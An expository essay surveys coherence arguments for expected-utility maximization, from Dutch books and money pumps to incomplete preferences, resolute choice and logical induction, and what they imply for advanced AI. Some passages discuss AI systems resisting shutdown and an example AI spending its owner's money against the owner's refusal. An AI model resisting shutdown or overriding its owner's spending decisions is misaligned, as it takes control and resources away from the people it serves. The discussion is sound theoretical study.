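Random prices also remove the danger of a better-informed bookie. In a footnote, Yudkowsky points out that a counterparty's choice to buy or sell is evidence about the bet, but a randomly drawn price is not.

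Random prices cost an agent much less than an exploiter would, though. The bookie in the coin example took 30 cents from an agent with the same degrees of belief, more than 13 times as much. This ratio grows as the inconsistency shrinks. If an agent's two degrees of belief add up to 1 + *e*, a bookie can take *e* dollars from it, while random prices cost it only *e*²/4 dollars compared with an agent that has corrected both numbers equally. An agent whose degrees of belief add up to 1.02 would lose two cents to a bookie but only a hundredth of a cent to random prices. An agent that faces only random prices therefore has good reason to fix a large inconsistency but little reason to spend time or computation on a small one.

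The formula also holds for negative *e*. An agent with degrees of belief 0.4 and 0.5 loses a quarter of a cent on average because it fails to buy cheap tickets.

The loss can also be zero. Suppose a shop sells both tickets only at 10, 25, 40, 75 or 90 cents. The coherent and incoherent agents both buy at the three lower prices and refuse at the two higher ones, so they always end up with the same amount.

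The statistician Mark Schervish gave the general form of this calculation in 1989. Let *m(q)* say how often each price comes up, or how much is at stake when it does. The two payoffs become

$$\int_0^c (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^c q\,m(q)\,dq$$

A scoring rule grades a forecast by comparing it with what happened, and it is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule corresponds to some choice of *m*. Uniform prices give a version of the Brier score, the squared-error measure often used for weather forecasts. De Finetti had already shown for squared error that every incoherent set of forecasts does worse, in every possible case, than some coherent set. Later work extended this to other continuous scoring rules that give honest forecasters a strictly better expected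 score than dishonest ones. The shop with five prices has no such guarantee, because *m* is zero over wide ranges and an agent can change its beliefs within them without changing its score.

In 2017 the philosopher Ben Levinstein used Schervish's theorem to connect accuracy with practical success. On his account, the right scoring rule for an agent depends on the decisions it expects to face. A doctor who operates whenever the chance of a tumour is above 10% needs accurate probabilities near 10%, but confusing 60% with 70% doesn't affect whether she operates. If two sets of beliefs lead an agent to the same choice in every decision it faces, neither serves it better.

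This argument relies on the frequency and stakes of ordinary decisions instead of on an exploiter. That strengthens the forecast, since an agent that makes many varied decisions will sometimes meet prices that expose its inconsistencies. But like a Dutch book, the argument applies only to beliefs. It assumes that the agent wants money, values every cent equally and judges each ticket separately.

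### A farmer and the complete class theorem

Yudkowsky considers the real argument for multiplying utilities by probabilities to be the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. He says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration, but a small case shows how it works.

A farmer decides each evening whether to cover her crop. Covering it costs 2 and protects it completely. If she leaves it uncovered, she loses 10 on a frosty night and nothing on a mild one. Her alarm goes off before 80% of frosty nights and 20% of mild ones. She has four possible policies, not counting mixtures of them.

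| Policy | Average loss on frosty nights | Average loss on mild nights | Best if she thinks the chance of frost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover | 2 | 2 | at least 1/2 |
| Cover if the alarm goes off | 3.6 | 0.4 | between 1/17 and 1/2 |
| Never cover | 10 | 0 | at most 1/17 |
| Cover only if the alarm stays silent | 8.4 | 1.6 | never best |

The last policy is dominated, since covering when the alarm goes off does better on both frosty and frost-free nights. None of the other three is dominated, and an expected-utility maximizer would choose each of them for some prior probability of frost, meaning her degree of belief before she knows whether the alarm will go off. A farmer who covers when the alarm goes off may never have thought about probability, but she acts as though she began with a prior of, say, 0.3 and updated it by conditionalization. An alarm would raise it to about 0.63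 and silence would lower it to about 0.10. Covering is worthwhile above 0.2, where the expected loss from frost is greater than the cost of covering.

The general proof is easiest to picture on a graph where each policy is a point, with its loss on frosty nights along one axis and its loss on mild nights along the other. Random mixtures of the four policies fill in the polygon between the points. An undominated policy lies on the edge of the polygon nearest to zero, where a straight line can touch the polygon without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the odds of frost for which the policy is best. With more possible states of the world, the graph has more dimensions, but the idea is the same.

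Nobody is trying to exploit the farmer, and the weather doesn't depend on what she believes. The theorem also gives her a reason to be consistent across decisions. Suppose she has two identical fields, never covers the first and always covers the second. Each policy is undominated by itself, but the first makes sense only if frost is unlikely and the second only if it is likely. Together they lose 12 on a frosty night and 2 on a mild one. If she followed the alarm in both fields, she would lose 7.2 and 0.8. The waste appears once she adds up the losses from both fields, as it would for Robert if he were allowed to merge his budgets. If two farmers with separate incomes each owned one of the fields, they could disagree about frost without either following a dominated policy.

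However, the theorem takes the losses as given. Arbital's statement of it starts from a set of possible worlds and "a quantitative utility function on outcomes". The farmer in the example already has a number for every result. Numbers can't be ranked in a cycle, so someone with the professor's cyclic preferences could not fill in the table.

The table also ranks policies by average loss, which assumes that the farmer cares about averages when she knows the chances. Someone with the Allais preferences, who attaches special importance to certainty, might reject that. She might want to cover the crop every night because she is then certain to lose 2, and object that the table ranks this no better than an average loss of 2. The theorem therefore supports using probabilities for uncertain states of the world once an agent has utilities and averages them over known chances, but it gives no reason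 to have utilities in the first place.

### Saying what was lost

Without an exploiter, it can be hard to say what an agent has lost. A dean who sells the professor his own contract gains $60. The traveller's only possible loss is the three fares she paid, and they count as a loss only if she would rather have kept the money, which has to be shown.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* avoids this difficulty by stipulation. Its setting has no exploiter, the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state, and the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. The traveller's round trip therefore cost her something only if the final state includes her wallet and she prefers it fuller. If only the city counts, she has lost nothing by ending where she began. If every final state is equally good, no behaviour can be wasteful.

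An agent could also care about the journey. The AI researcher Rohin Shah built his criticism of coherence arguments on this possibility. Let *h* be the whole history of the world so far and *a* an action. Then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would in fact do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Any agent's behavior maximizes a utility function that assigns the highest possible utility to whatever the agent does at each step. Even a robot that twitches at random can therefore count as an expected-utility maximizer, though it pursues nothing that people would recognize as a goal. Shah concludes that coherence arguments alone cannot show that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

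Bales applies a similar construction to a trader who spends three pennies trading an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. The trader may prefer a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. These preferences don't form a cycle, and the trader spent the three pennies getting exactly what they wanted at each step.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object in the universe maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. It replies that anything worth modelling as an expected-utility maximizer will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever models it. We can predict many of a chess program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, but we would need to know the twitching robot's every twitch before we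 could write down its utility function. However, this reply covers only systems that people already find it useful to model in this way, and gives no reason to expect that advanced AI will be among them.

Something counts as a loss only if it deprives the agent of a resource or outcome that the agent wants independently of the choices being examined. Yudkowsky identifies time as such a resource in his footnote about moving pizza slices around. An effective agent can usually turn time into other things it wants, so it gets less of those things when it wastes time. An agent with nothing else to do might lose nothing by spending the same hours this way.

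*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page by the research group AI Impacts, tries to derive the loss from cyclic preferences alone. An agent with cyclic preferences over three fruits pays for a series of trades that ends with the fruit it started with. If money can buy all three fruits, the agent has given up something it wants and gained nothing, because it also prefers any fruit to none.

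However, the page also mentions that the agent might conclude that losing the money was good, since each swap was an improvement by its own preferences. Conflicting preferences don't by themselves determine which of them the agent should use to judge the result. A want from outside the cycle, such as the traveller's need for rent money, would settle whether the fares were a loss.

Grace (2021) answers Shah more directly in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agrees that no behaviour is impossible for a coherent agent, but argues that coherence still matters for forecasting if it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

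Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is not being money-pumped by the airline, because she wanted the trip. Grace contrasts this with an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for its user. The program agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for evening-only use. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 plan gave.

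Suppose the assistant's choices in fact come from wanting the user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and it weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then it has wasted money it wanted the user to keep, even though an observer could explain the same choices by saying that it likes agreeing to offers or wanted exactly this sequence. The gym need not have known anything about the assistant's preferences, since discounts for quiet hours are common.

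Grace uses an example of two couples in parked cars to show that agents whose behaviour looks the same can differ internally in ways that matter. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace expects an agent that resolves such a conflict to end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it has been indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for one exact sequence of purchases. An observer can always describe the agent with a utility function like Shah's, but on this view removing inconsistencies is unlikely to produce one. She offers this as a plausible guess.

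Her reply requires the system to have something like preferences distinct from its behaviour. She admits that it isn't obvious what these would be, and that the arguments may not apply to a system that only has tendencies to act in certain ways. Bales's definition of a preference as a disposition to choose makes the problem harder, because it leaves no inner preference to compare with the behaviour. Even so, dispositions in other situations can provide evidence. If the assistant reliably picks the cheaper of two identical memberships when it sees them side by side, that is a reason to count the extra dollar as a loss. If it also overpays in those cases, Shah's reading becomes more plausible.

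An agent can also be coherent and still waste its owner's money. Grace imagines an AI that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. On a Tuesday, it spends $15 of its owner's money on a red ball, though the owner had refused to buy one for $13. The purchase is a loss by the owner's preferences but not by the AI's, since the AI was willing to pay $15.

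## Ways to avoid the loss without maximizing expected utility

Even if an exploiter turns up, knows the agent's preferences and has the right goods to offer, the agent might keep its preferences and refuse the trade that would complete the pump. On the usual argument, the agent's only options are to lose money or become an expected-utility maximizer.

This third possibility is central to *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley reviews the results that writers on AI have cited and finds none stating that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer or else be liable to follow a dominated strategy. Representation theorems don't involve losses, Dutch book theorems cover only beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves Gustafsson's money pumps, which rely on assumptions that someone could reject. His pumps for the other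 axioms also presuppose completeness, so Thornley concentrates on completeness.

Some readers thought Thornley was only disputing the word "theorem". One critic added that a very powerful AI could easily violate an axiom in some trivial situation that never arises, and that nobody had denied this. Thornley replied that his objection was different. He claims that some agents with incomplete preferences would be safe from money pumps even if they faced every possible one.

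### A rule for agents with preferential gaps

Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses an option if it prefers something it turned down earlier. Suppose that in the Single-Souring Money Pump, the woman has swapped the Fabergé egg and a dollar for the wedding album. When the exploiter then offers her the egg without the dollar, she keeps the album, because she prefers the egg with the dollar and has already turned that down. She could also have refused the first offer. Either way, she ends up with something she doesn't rank below what she started with.

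The rule never requires her to act against her preferences here, since she has no preference between the album and the egg. Thornley proves this more generally for agents that have transitive strict preferences, know which offers are coming and use backward induction. Suppose the rule forbids B because the agent turned down A, which it prefers to B, and this leaves only C, which the agent likes even less than B. By transitivity, it prefers A to C as well as to B, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A when it could.

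The rule also defeats the Precaution Money Pump, in which she pays a dollar at the first offer because of what she might accept later. When the exploiter offers the album alone, she has already turned down the album plus a dollar, so under the rule she refuses and keeps the egg and both dollars. She can foresee this, so she has no reason to pay at the start.

One commenter on Thornley's essay also rejected the cautious principle from Gustafsson that this pump relies on. Suppose someone has a preferential gap between an apple and a banana. Under Gustafsson's principle, she should take the banana now if keeping the apple carried even a tiny risk of later swapping it for a slightly worse banana. The commenter argued that a preferential gap isn't a tie, so a tiny risk needn't decide the choice as it could in a tie.

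Real exploiters may not announce their offers in advance, as Thornley's proof assumes. But a trader who can always keep what she holds doesn't need the warning. Suppose she has so far turned down nothing that she prefers to her current holding. If the rule forbids the next offer, she prefers something she turned down to that offer. She can't also prefer the offer to her holding, because by transitivity she would then prefer the thing she turned down to her holding, contrary to the supposition. She can therefore refuse without acting against her preferences. As long as she also never takes the worse of two things she can compare, the supposition stays true after every trade. She may still miss gains because of surprise offers, but a series of them can't leave her with something worse than she once had.

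The rule needs an exception for cases where uncertainty is resolved between choices. Suppose she owns a lottery ticket and turns down $40 for it. The ticket loses, and a collector offers her $39 for the otherwise worthless slip. Without the exception, the rule would make her refuse, because she once turned down $40. Thornley added the exception after a commenter described a case with this structure.

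### Whether past offers matter

Gustafsson had already considered this kind of rule in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he calls it the Conservative Approach. Under this rule, an agent follows a plan it has adopted unless it prefers not to. He accepts that the rule would block his pump for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it. But he argues that the woman has no reason to rule out the egg at the second offer, because it isn't worse than the album and the egg with the dollar is no longer available.

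*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on the forum LessWrong, objects to this argument's principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach. The questioner takes this to mean that the agent has no memory, and asks why someone with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings shouldn't look through the whole decision tree, choose an ending in which he hasn't been money-pumped, and refuse any trade that leads to a different one.

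One commenter defended the memoryless case as a toy problem that shows what matters about agents trying to achieve things in the world. Another replied that an agent that cares about whole histories can also be trying to achieve things, and that money pumps show much less about such an agent.

When Thornley's critics and defenders discussed memory, Gustafsson replied that his objection had nothing to do with it. The woman may remember what she turned down and still have no reason to care. He also pointed out that wanting to avoid money pumps is not by itself a reason to favour Thornley's rule, since an agent can also avoid them by completing its preferences.

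This is a fair point about rationality, but it doesn't support the forecast. If both methods prevent the loss, we can't infer from the threat of loss which one a system will adopt. Thornley notes that the forecast needs its own version of Gustafsson's principle, namely that advanced systems will *in fact* ignore options they can no longer reach. A purchasing system that logs declined offers and consults the log before each trade would be a counterexample, whether or not its choices are rational in Gustafsson's sense.

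### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Thornley's essay that he would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. Where the agent's preferences had a gap, he would swap the goods in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, since an agent with no preference between them presumably wouldn't object. He argued that adding the complete class theorem gives at least one coherence theorem.

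But an agent that follows Thornley's rule does object to some of those swaps. Thornley also replied that the penny trades rule out only cycles, not every violation of transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, yet have a gap between A and C. Another commenter tried to pump this agent by first letting it choose between A and C. If it picked C, he would sell it B for a penny and then A for another, leaving it with A minus two cents. Thornley answered that an agent with foresight would see that picking C leads to A minus two cents, and would pick A.

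The complete class theorem doesn't apply to such an agent either, because no single set of numbers represents its preferences.

Yudkowsky compared this to pointing at a rock, which nobody can get to follow a dominated strategy because it has no preferences. He argued that the rock hardly refutes a theorem about powerful agents. Thornley replied that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. The agent he has in mind could be as powerful as anyone likes and have many strong preferences, while its preferences over some options remain incomplete.

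A third participant described an agent that always wants more apples and more bananas, never weighs one fruit against the other, and follows Thornley's rule. He asked what advantage an equally intelligent expected-utility maximizer would have over it. One possible answer is that the maximizer would collect gains that the other agent misses.

### One agent or a committee

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes agents with gaps in their preferences. One such agent prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, so it never swaps one for the other. Wentworth models it as a committee of two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, that makes a change only if both accept it. He argues that committees requiring unanimity can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options, and that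 they never pay to return to where they started. He suggests that financial markets work similarly, since traders don't spontaneously redistribute their wealth among themselves.

Keeping what one has unless offered something strictly better protects against the Single-Souring pump, but Thornley points out that it can miss a free gain. Suppose the woman has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If she follows this policy, she refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. Thornley's own rule, taken literally, doesn't prevent her from missing the dollar either, because she hasn't turned anything down before the first offer.

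Wentworth later changed his mind about incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that such preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, and that a committee could do better by signing a contract. In their example, John and David share a pizza and each can veto a swap.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
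| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree to give up these two vetoes.

The terms matter. Suppose they start with mushroom on 100 evenings and anchovy on another 100, and get at most one offer an evening. Somebody offers anchovy on 20 of the mushroom evenings and pepperoni on 60 of the anchovy evenings.

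| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total utility | David's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 80 | 60 | 60 | 400 | 380 |
| John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 320 | 420 |

David would reject the second agreement. The third keeps the average number of anchovy evenings the same and turns 20 mushroom evenings into pepperoni evenings, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with preferential gaps has a similar incentive to complete its preferences, either by committing itself in advance or by modifying itself. If they are right, preferential gaps can leave an agent worse off even when no one is exploiting it.

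They also list weaknesses in the argument. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, though the authors suggest that a designer or a training process could supply the foresight instead. John and David may also disagree about which offers are likely, in which case no single contract may appeal to both. Real contracts take effort to write, and bargainers who hide how much they want something can fail to reach a deal that would benefit everyone.

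### Planning without a complete ranking

Sami Petersen disputes the claim that gaps lead to dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans its current preferences allow and picks one that none of the others beat when judged from an earlier point. The woman with the egg would see that two swaps lead to the egg and a dollar, so she wouldn't simply keep the egg. If John and David knew that they would be offered anchovy and then pepperoni on the same evening, they would accept both swaps.

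Petersen proves that an agent following this rule with backward induction neither accepts sure losses nor misses sure gains, even under uncertainty. When several choices are acceptable at a later node, the agent works out what would follow from each and compares the results. The agent's preferences needn't be fully transitive, as long as no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, returns to its start with a strict preference along the way.

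Such an agent can still look like an expected-utility maximizer within a single problem. If John and David can randomize, any arrangement that they can't improve for one without harming the other maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. This follows from the same geometry that matched each of the farmer's undominated policies to a probability of frost. For example, the third agreement in the table does as well as any other if David's utility counts double. But the committee need not use the same weights for its next decision, as it would have to if it had one fixed utility function.

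In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, Charlie Steiner suspected that Thornley's rule would eventually produce the same behaviour as complete preferences. Each choice restricts later ones. Once the woman has turned down the album for the egg, she can't later accept a worse egg she ranks below that album. Thornley conceded that after a sufficiently wide variety of decisions the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but added that this might take a very long time or never happen.

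Petersen calls this process trammelling. He shows that for agents that don't know what their future choices will look like, no completion occurs if no new options appear. If new options appear, the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits how much completion can occur.

When the agent does know what is coming, Petersen warns against mistaking a choice for a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may pick the hay arbitrarily. Once it sets off, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but we can't infer that it preferred hay to water.

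The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that willingly shut down. If competent agents tend to fill their gaps, as Wentworth and Lorell argue, that willingness may not last.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent with preferential gaps can follow Thornley's rule without acting against its preferences, but an agent that violates independence may not be able to. In the Independence Money Pump built on Yudkowsky's gambles, such an agent pays a penny before the coin toss to cancel a later offer, because it knows that after tails it would move the switch and take a sure $1 million.

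A *resolute* agent decides before the toss to leave the switch alone and keeps its penny. If the coin lands tails, it sticks to the plan and turns down the sure million, although it would take the million if it had made no plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in 1990.

The March 2026 essay defending agents that violate independence starts from a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and, at every node, considers only what is still possible. The essay keeps the first condition and drops the second. It compares this to geometers dropping Euclid's parallel postulate and finding that other consistent geometries were possible.

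He originally claimed that agents who plan by backward induction were also immune to money pumps, since they never make plans they will later abandon. Thornley pointed out in the comments that the agent that pays a penny to cancel its later option carries out its plan, but has still paid for something it could have kept for free. The author accepted the correction and added a note to the essay. Of the two approaches he defended, only resolute choice avoids the money pump.

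Other commenters challenged his main example, a research programme called ergodicity economics. It advises a gambler whose wealth multiplies from bet to bet to maximize its long-run growth rate, which amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. The essay's author thinks this violates independence because the right way to value a gamble changes with the process that generates the gambles. One commenter replied that the gambler can keep the logarithm of final wealth as its utility function throughout and change only how much it bets. Another noted that an expected-utility maximizer also sticks to its plans, so sticking to plans is no evidence that a gambler violates independence.

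The author also defends the Allais preferences as reasonable. Some readers objected that winning nothing after giving up a sure million brings extra disappointment, which makes it a different outcome. If so, the preferences may not violate independence. One of them suggested a cleaner case in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns the result. The author answered that if any difference in context can count as a different outcome, no behaviour could violate independence.

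Thornley's remaining complaint was that the essay barely addresses the arguments against resolute choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice, including the Conservative Approach, and rejects them all.

On the *Counter-Preferential* version, the agent leaves the switch alone after tails even though it prefers, all things considered, to move it. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against such a preference. A defender can reply that the plan serves the agent's ends because following it is better than what the agent would have faced without a plan. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason before the toss, but after the toss the alternative to following the plan is a sure million.

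Rabinowicz reaches a milder conclusion in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately. For a forecast, it matters more that resolute agents keep their money. Developers who select systems by their final balance could end up with resolute ones, whether or not philosophers consider the choice after tails rational.

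In the *Revision* version, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that after tails it actually wants to leave the switch alone. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, something was wrong with them. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". But the agent might change only its preference about this switch on this occasion. That may concede that something was wrong with its original preferences, but it falls far short of making the agent an expected-utility maximizer.

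The *Constraint* version makes the agent unable to depart from its plan. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people who have made a plan can still break it. Software might be able to bind itself, for example by sending a broker an instruction that it can't withdraw. Gustafsson's second objection, which also applies to such software, is that the ability to bind oneself is an extra option at the start, so an agent that has it is no longer in the original pump. If binding itself costs more than the exploiter's fee, the agent will pay the fee. That is correct, but it also means that a real exploiter has to find an agent that can't bind itself for less than the fee.

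On the *Fine-Grained* version, the agent cares about keeping to its plans, so a sure million gained by breaking one is a different and less attractive outcome. Gustafsson objects that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the original reasons have lapsed. He also thinks an agent that refuses a good trade merely to avoid having been pumped gives weight to a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory of choice would not do. Developers might train a system to value its commitments because customers rely on them, and an exploiter would then have to deal with the system's actual preferences.

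### Repair on demand

An agent that can revise its preferences for a single occasion may never need to settle them in general. It could act on its conflicting preferences most of the time and resolve the conflict only when it foresees a money pump. A commenter on Thornley's essay observed that even an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid being pumped by never taking the option that would complete the pump. The commenter also noted that an agent may have to give up some of what it cares about to satisfy the axioms.

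Suppose the professor with the three contracts adopts this approach. He prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and holds A. When he recognizes a pump, he treats A as the best contract until the dealings end.

| Situation | What he chooses |
|---|---|
| The corrupt dean runs the Upfront pump | keeps A and pays nothing |
| An honest dean offers A or B | A |
| An honest dean offers B or C | B |
| An honest dean offers A or C | C |

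Someone who watched him only with the corrupt dean would conclude that he ranked A first, because his choices would match those of a coherent agent with that ranking. But his preferences are still cyclic with the honest dean, so the exploiter has made him coherent only in the dealings where exploitation was possible.

This works only if he can recognize a pump. The dean could spread the offers over several years or make them through different colleagues, so that each looked isolated. The professor might then do better to settle on A for good, but he would have to turn down C whenever someone honestly offered it. Suppose that, by the preference he would give up, C is worth $300 more to him than A, and that an unrecognized pump costs him $60. If he can't tell the two kinds of offer apart, settling on A leaves him better off only if he expects more than five pumps for every honest offer of C.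 If each pump took $3,000 instead, he would break even at one pump for every ten honest offers.

Predictable repairs also create a new weakness. If the dean wants the professor to stay in post A, he can make the first moves of a money pump just to suppress the professor's preference for C. The professor loses no money, but the dean has influenced his choice.

How coherent such an agent becomes depends on which exploiters exist, what they trade in and how well they hide. A trading system that deals with thousands of strangers might develop coherent preferences over everything it buys and sells. Its preferences could still have conflicts or gaps on matters outside those trades, such as how long it keeps running before its operators switch it off. The prediction that advanced systems will resist shutdown depends on preferences of this second kind, and the strangers' offers would give the system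 no reason to make them coherent.

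## Agents with limited computation

The professor who repairs his preferences on demand has to recognize a pump first. That takes computation, and so does satisfying the axioms in the first place. Dutch book and money-pump theorems describe agents that see every logical consequence of their beliefs and can compare all their options. No real agent or exploiter can do this.

### What full coherence would take

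If one claim implies another, a coherent agent believes the second at least as strongly as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how demanding this is. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, every claim implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A coherent agent must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't computed the digit and gives it a 10% chance of being a 7 is incoherent, although 10% seems sensible.

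Everyday beliefs cause similar trouble. Suppose an agent has opinions about many compound claims built from 100 yes-or-no facts, such as "the supplier is late or the warehouse is full". The facts have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, about a million trillion trillion. The agent's opinions are coherent only if some assignment of probabilities to those combinations matches every opinion.

Checking even the agent's certainties for coherence is hard. They are coherent only if they can all be true together, and deciding whether a list of such claims can all be true is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the list's length) unless P = NP, which is still an open question.

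*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, concludes that we should not expect probability estimates made with limited computation to follow the laws of probability, because following those laws takes computation.

### Acting as if

The forecast about AI is only that advanced systems will behave *as if* they maximized expected utility, so perhaps they can skip the calculation. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defended rational models of the human mind in this way, pointing out that birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that the difficulty lies in matching every situation with its best response, whatever the method. They consider five possible meanings of "as if" and conclude that none avoids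 the problem.

| What might produce the choices | Why the problem remains |
|---|---|
| A physical process other than computation | Claims that soap bubbles or folding proteins quickly solve NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as satisfiability) have not held up |
| Unconscious or neural computation | The limit applies to every algorithm, including those that neural networks run |
| Answers that evolution or learning worked out in advance | No stored list covers an unlimited range of new situations |
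| Rules of thumb | They give a different answer from the rational model in infinitely many cases, so the agent isn't behaving as the model says |
| Approximation with a guaranteed margin of error | Staying within the margin can be intractable too |

A defender might answer that evolution could have produced a mind that needs no intractable calculations. According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, this only moves the intractability from the mind to evolution. The same worry applies to an AI system if its training is supposed to have removed the need for such calculations, since training also has limited computation.

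Bales takes these results seriously but doesn't think they settle the matter. An agent can maximize expected utility tractably if it describes the world coarsely enough. A courier with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, but one who only plans the order of five districts has 120 to compare. A courier who plans this way can't take account of a closed road within a district. Bales adds that a system might use tractable methods that come close to maximizing, in which case expected utility theory would still be a good, if imperfect, model of it.

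However, an agent that comes close to maximizing may still be easy to exploit, because a small margin of error limits the loss on each trade but not the number of trades. Suppose a purchasing system values a machine part at $101 or $99 depending on how the listing describes it, when the right figure is $100, so it is never wrong by more than 1%. A dealer who notices can sell the system the part under one description and buy it back under the other, making $2 each time for as long as the system keeps trading.

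### Errors that nobody can find

The dealer has to find an inconsistency before exploiting it. If finding it would take every possible exploiter a thousand years of computing, the agent will lose nothing to exploiters through that inconsistency. The agent could still lose something by chance, as the agent facing random prices did.

This gives a limited agent some protection, but an exploiter needs to find only one inconsistency, while the agent has to remove them all to be coherent. The exploiter may also be able to construct an inconsistency that is easy for him to detect but hard for the agent.

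Suppose the exploiter multiplies two secret 500-digit prime numbers and shows the agent only the product. Primes of that size end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the agent has a 0.25 degree of belief that the smaller one ends in 3. It actually ends in 7. The product already determines this, so the axioms require a degree of belief of 0. The exploiter sells the agent a ticket for 25 cents that pays $1 if the smaller prime ends in 3. The ticket cannot pay out in any consistent world, and setting up the trap took only one multiplication. Gustafsson's rule against better-informed exploiters would disqualify this exploiter, but the agent would still lose 25 cents.

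Whether an inconsistency is hidden therefore depends on who is looking for it and what they already know. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to define good reasoning, by specifying exactly who is looking for inconsistencies.

### Logical induction

They study a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it has more time to think. The set-up has five parts.

1. *Proofs.* A slow process adds to a list of proved sentences each day. On day *n*, for example, the list might hold every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.
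2. *Prices.* Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone may buy or sell shares at the reasoner's price. The price serves as the reasoner's probability.
3. *Traders.* A trader is a program that produces a set of orders each day, which can depend on all the prices so far. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it takes to write its orders for day *n* is polynomial in *n*.
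4. *Exploitation.* Each day, we value everything the trader has bought and sold in every world that the proofs so far leave open. The trader exploits the prices if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.
5. *The criterion.* The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

In symbols, let *T*ᵢ be the trader's orders on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives, and let *W(T)* be what orders *T* are worth in world *W*. The trader exploits the prices if the set

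$$\Big\{\, W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ is consistent with the proofs up to day } n \Big\}$$

is bounded below but not above.

Suppose a reasoner prices the sentence "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even" at 50 cents and its negation at 40 cents. A trader buys one share of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of them is worth $1, so the trader makes 10 cents without knowing anything about π. A single gain of 10 cents is too limited to count as exploitation, but if the reasoner makes the same mistake every day, the trader will be $36.50 ahead after a year and $365 ahead after ten, with no upper limit and no risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can't go on making this mistake. Its prices for a sentence and its negation must come to sum to 1, as must its prices for any fixed number of sentences of which exactly one is true, provided that a program can list the sets of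 sentences efficiently.

This holds even when nobody can tell which sentence is true. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run than anyone can wait. The reasoner's prices for the three possible outputs will sum to about 1 long before it could find the output by running the program.

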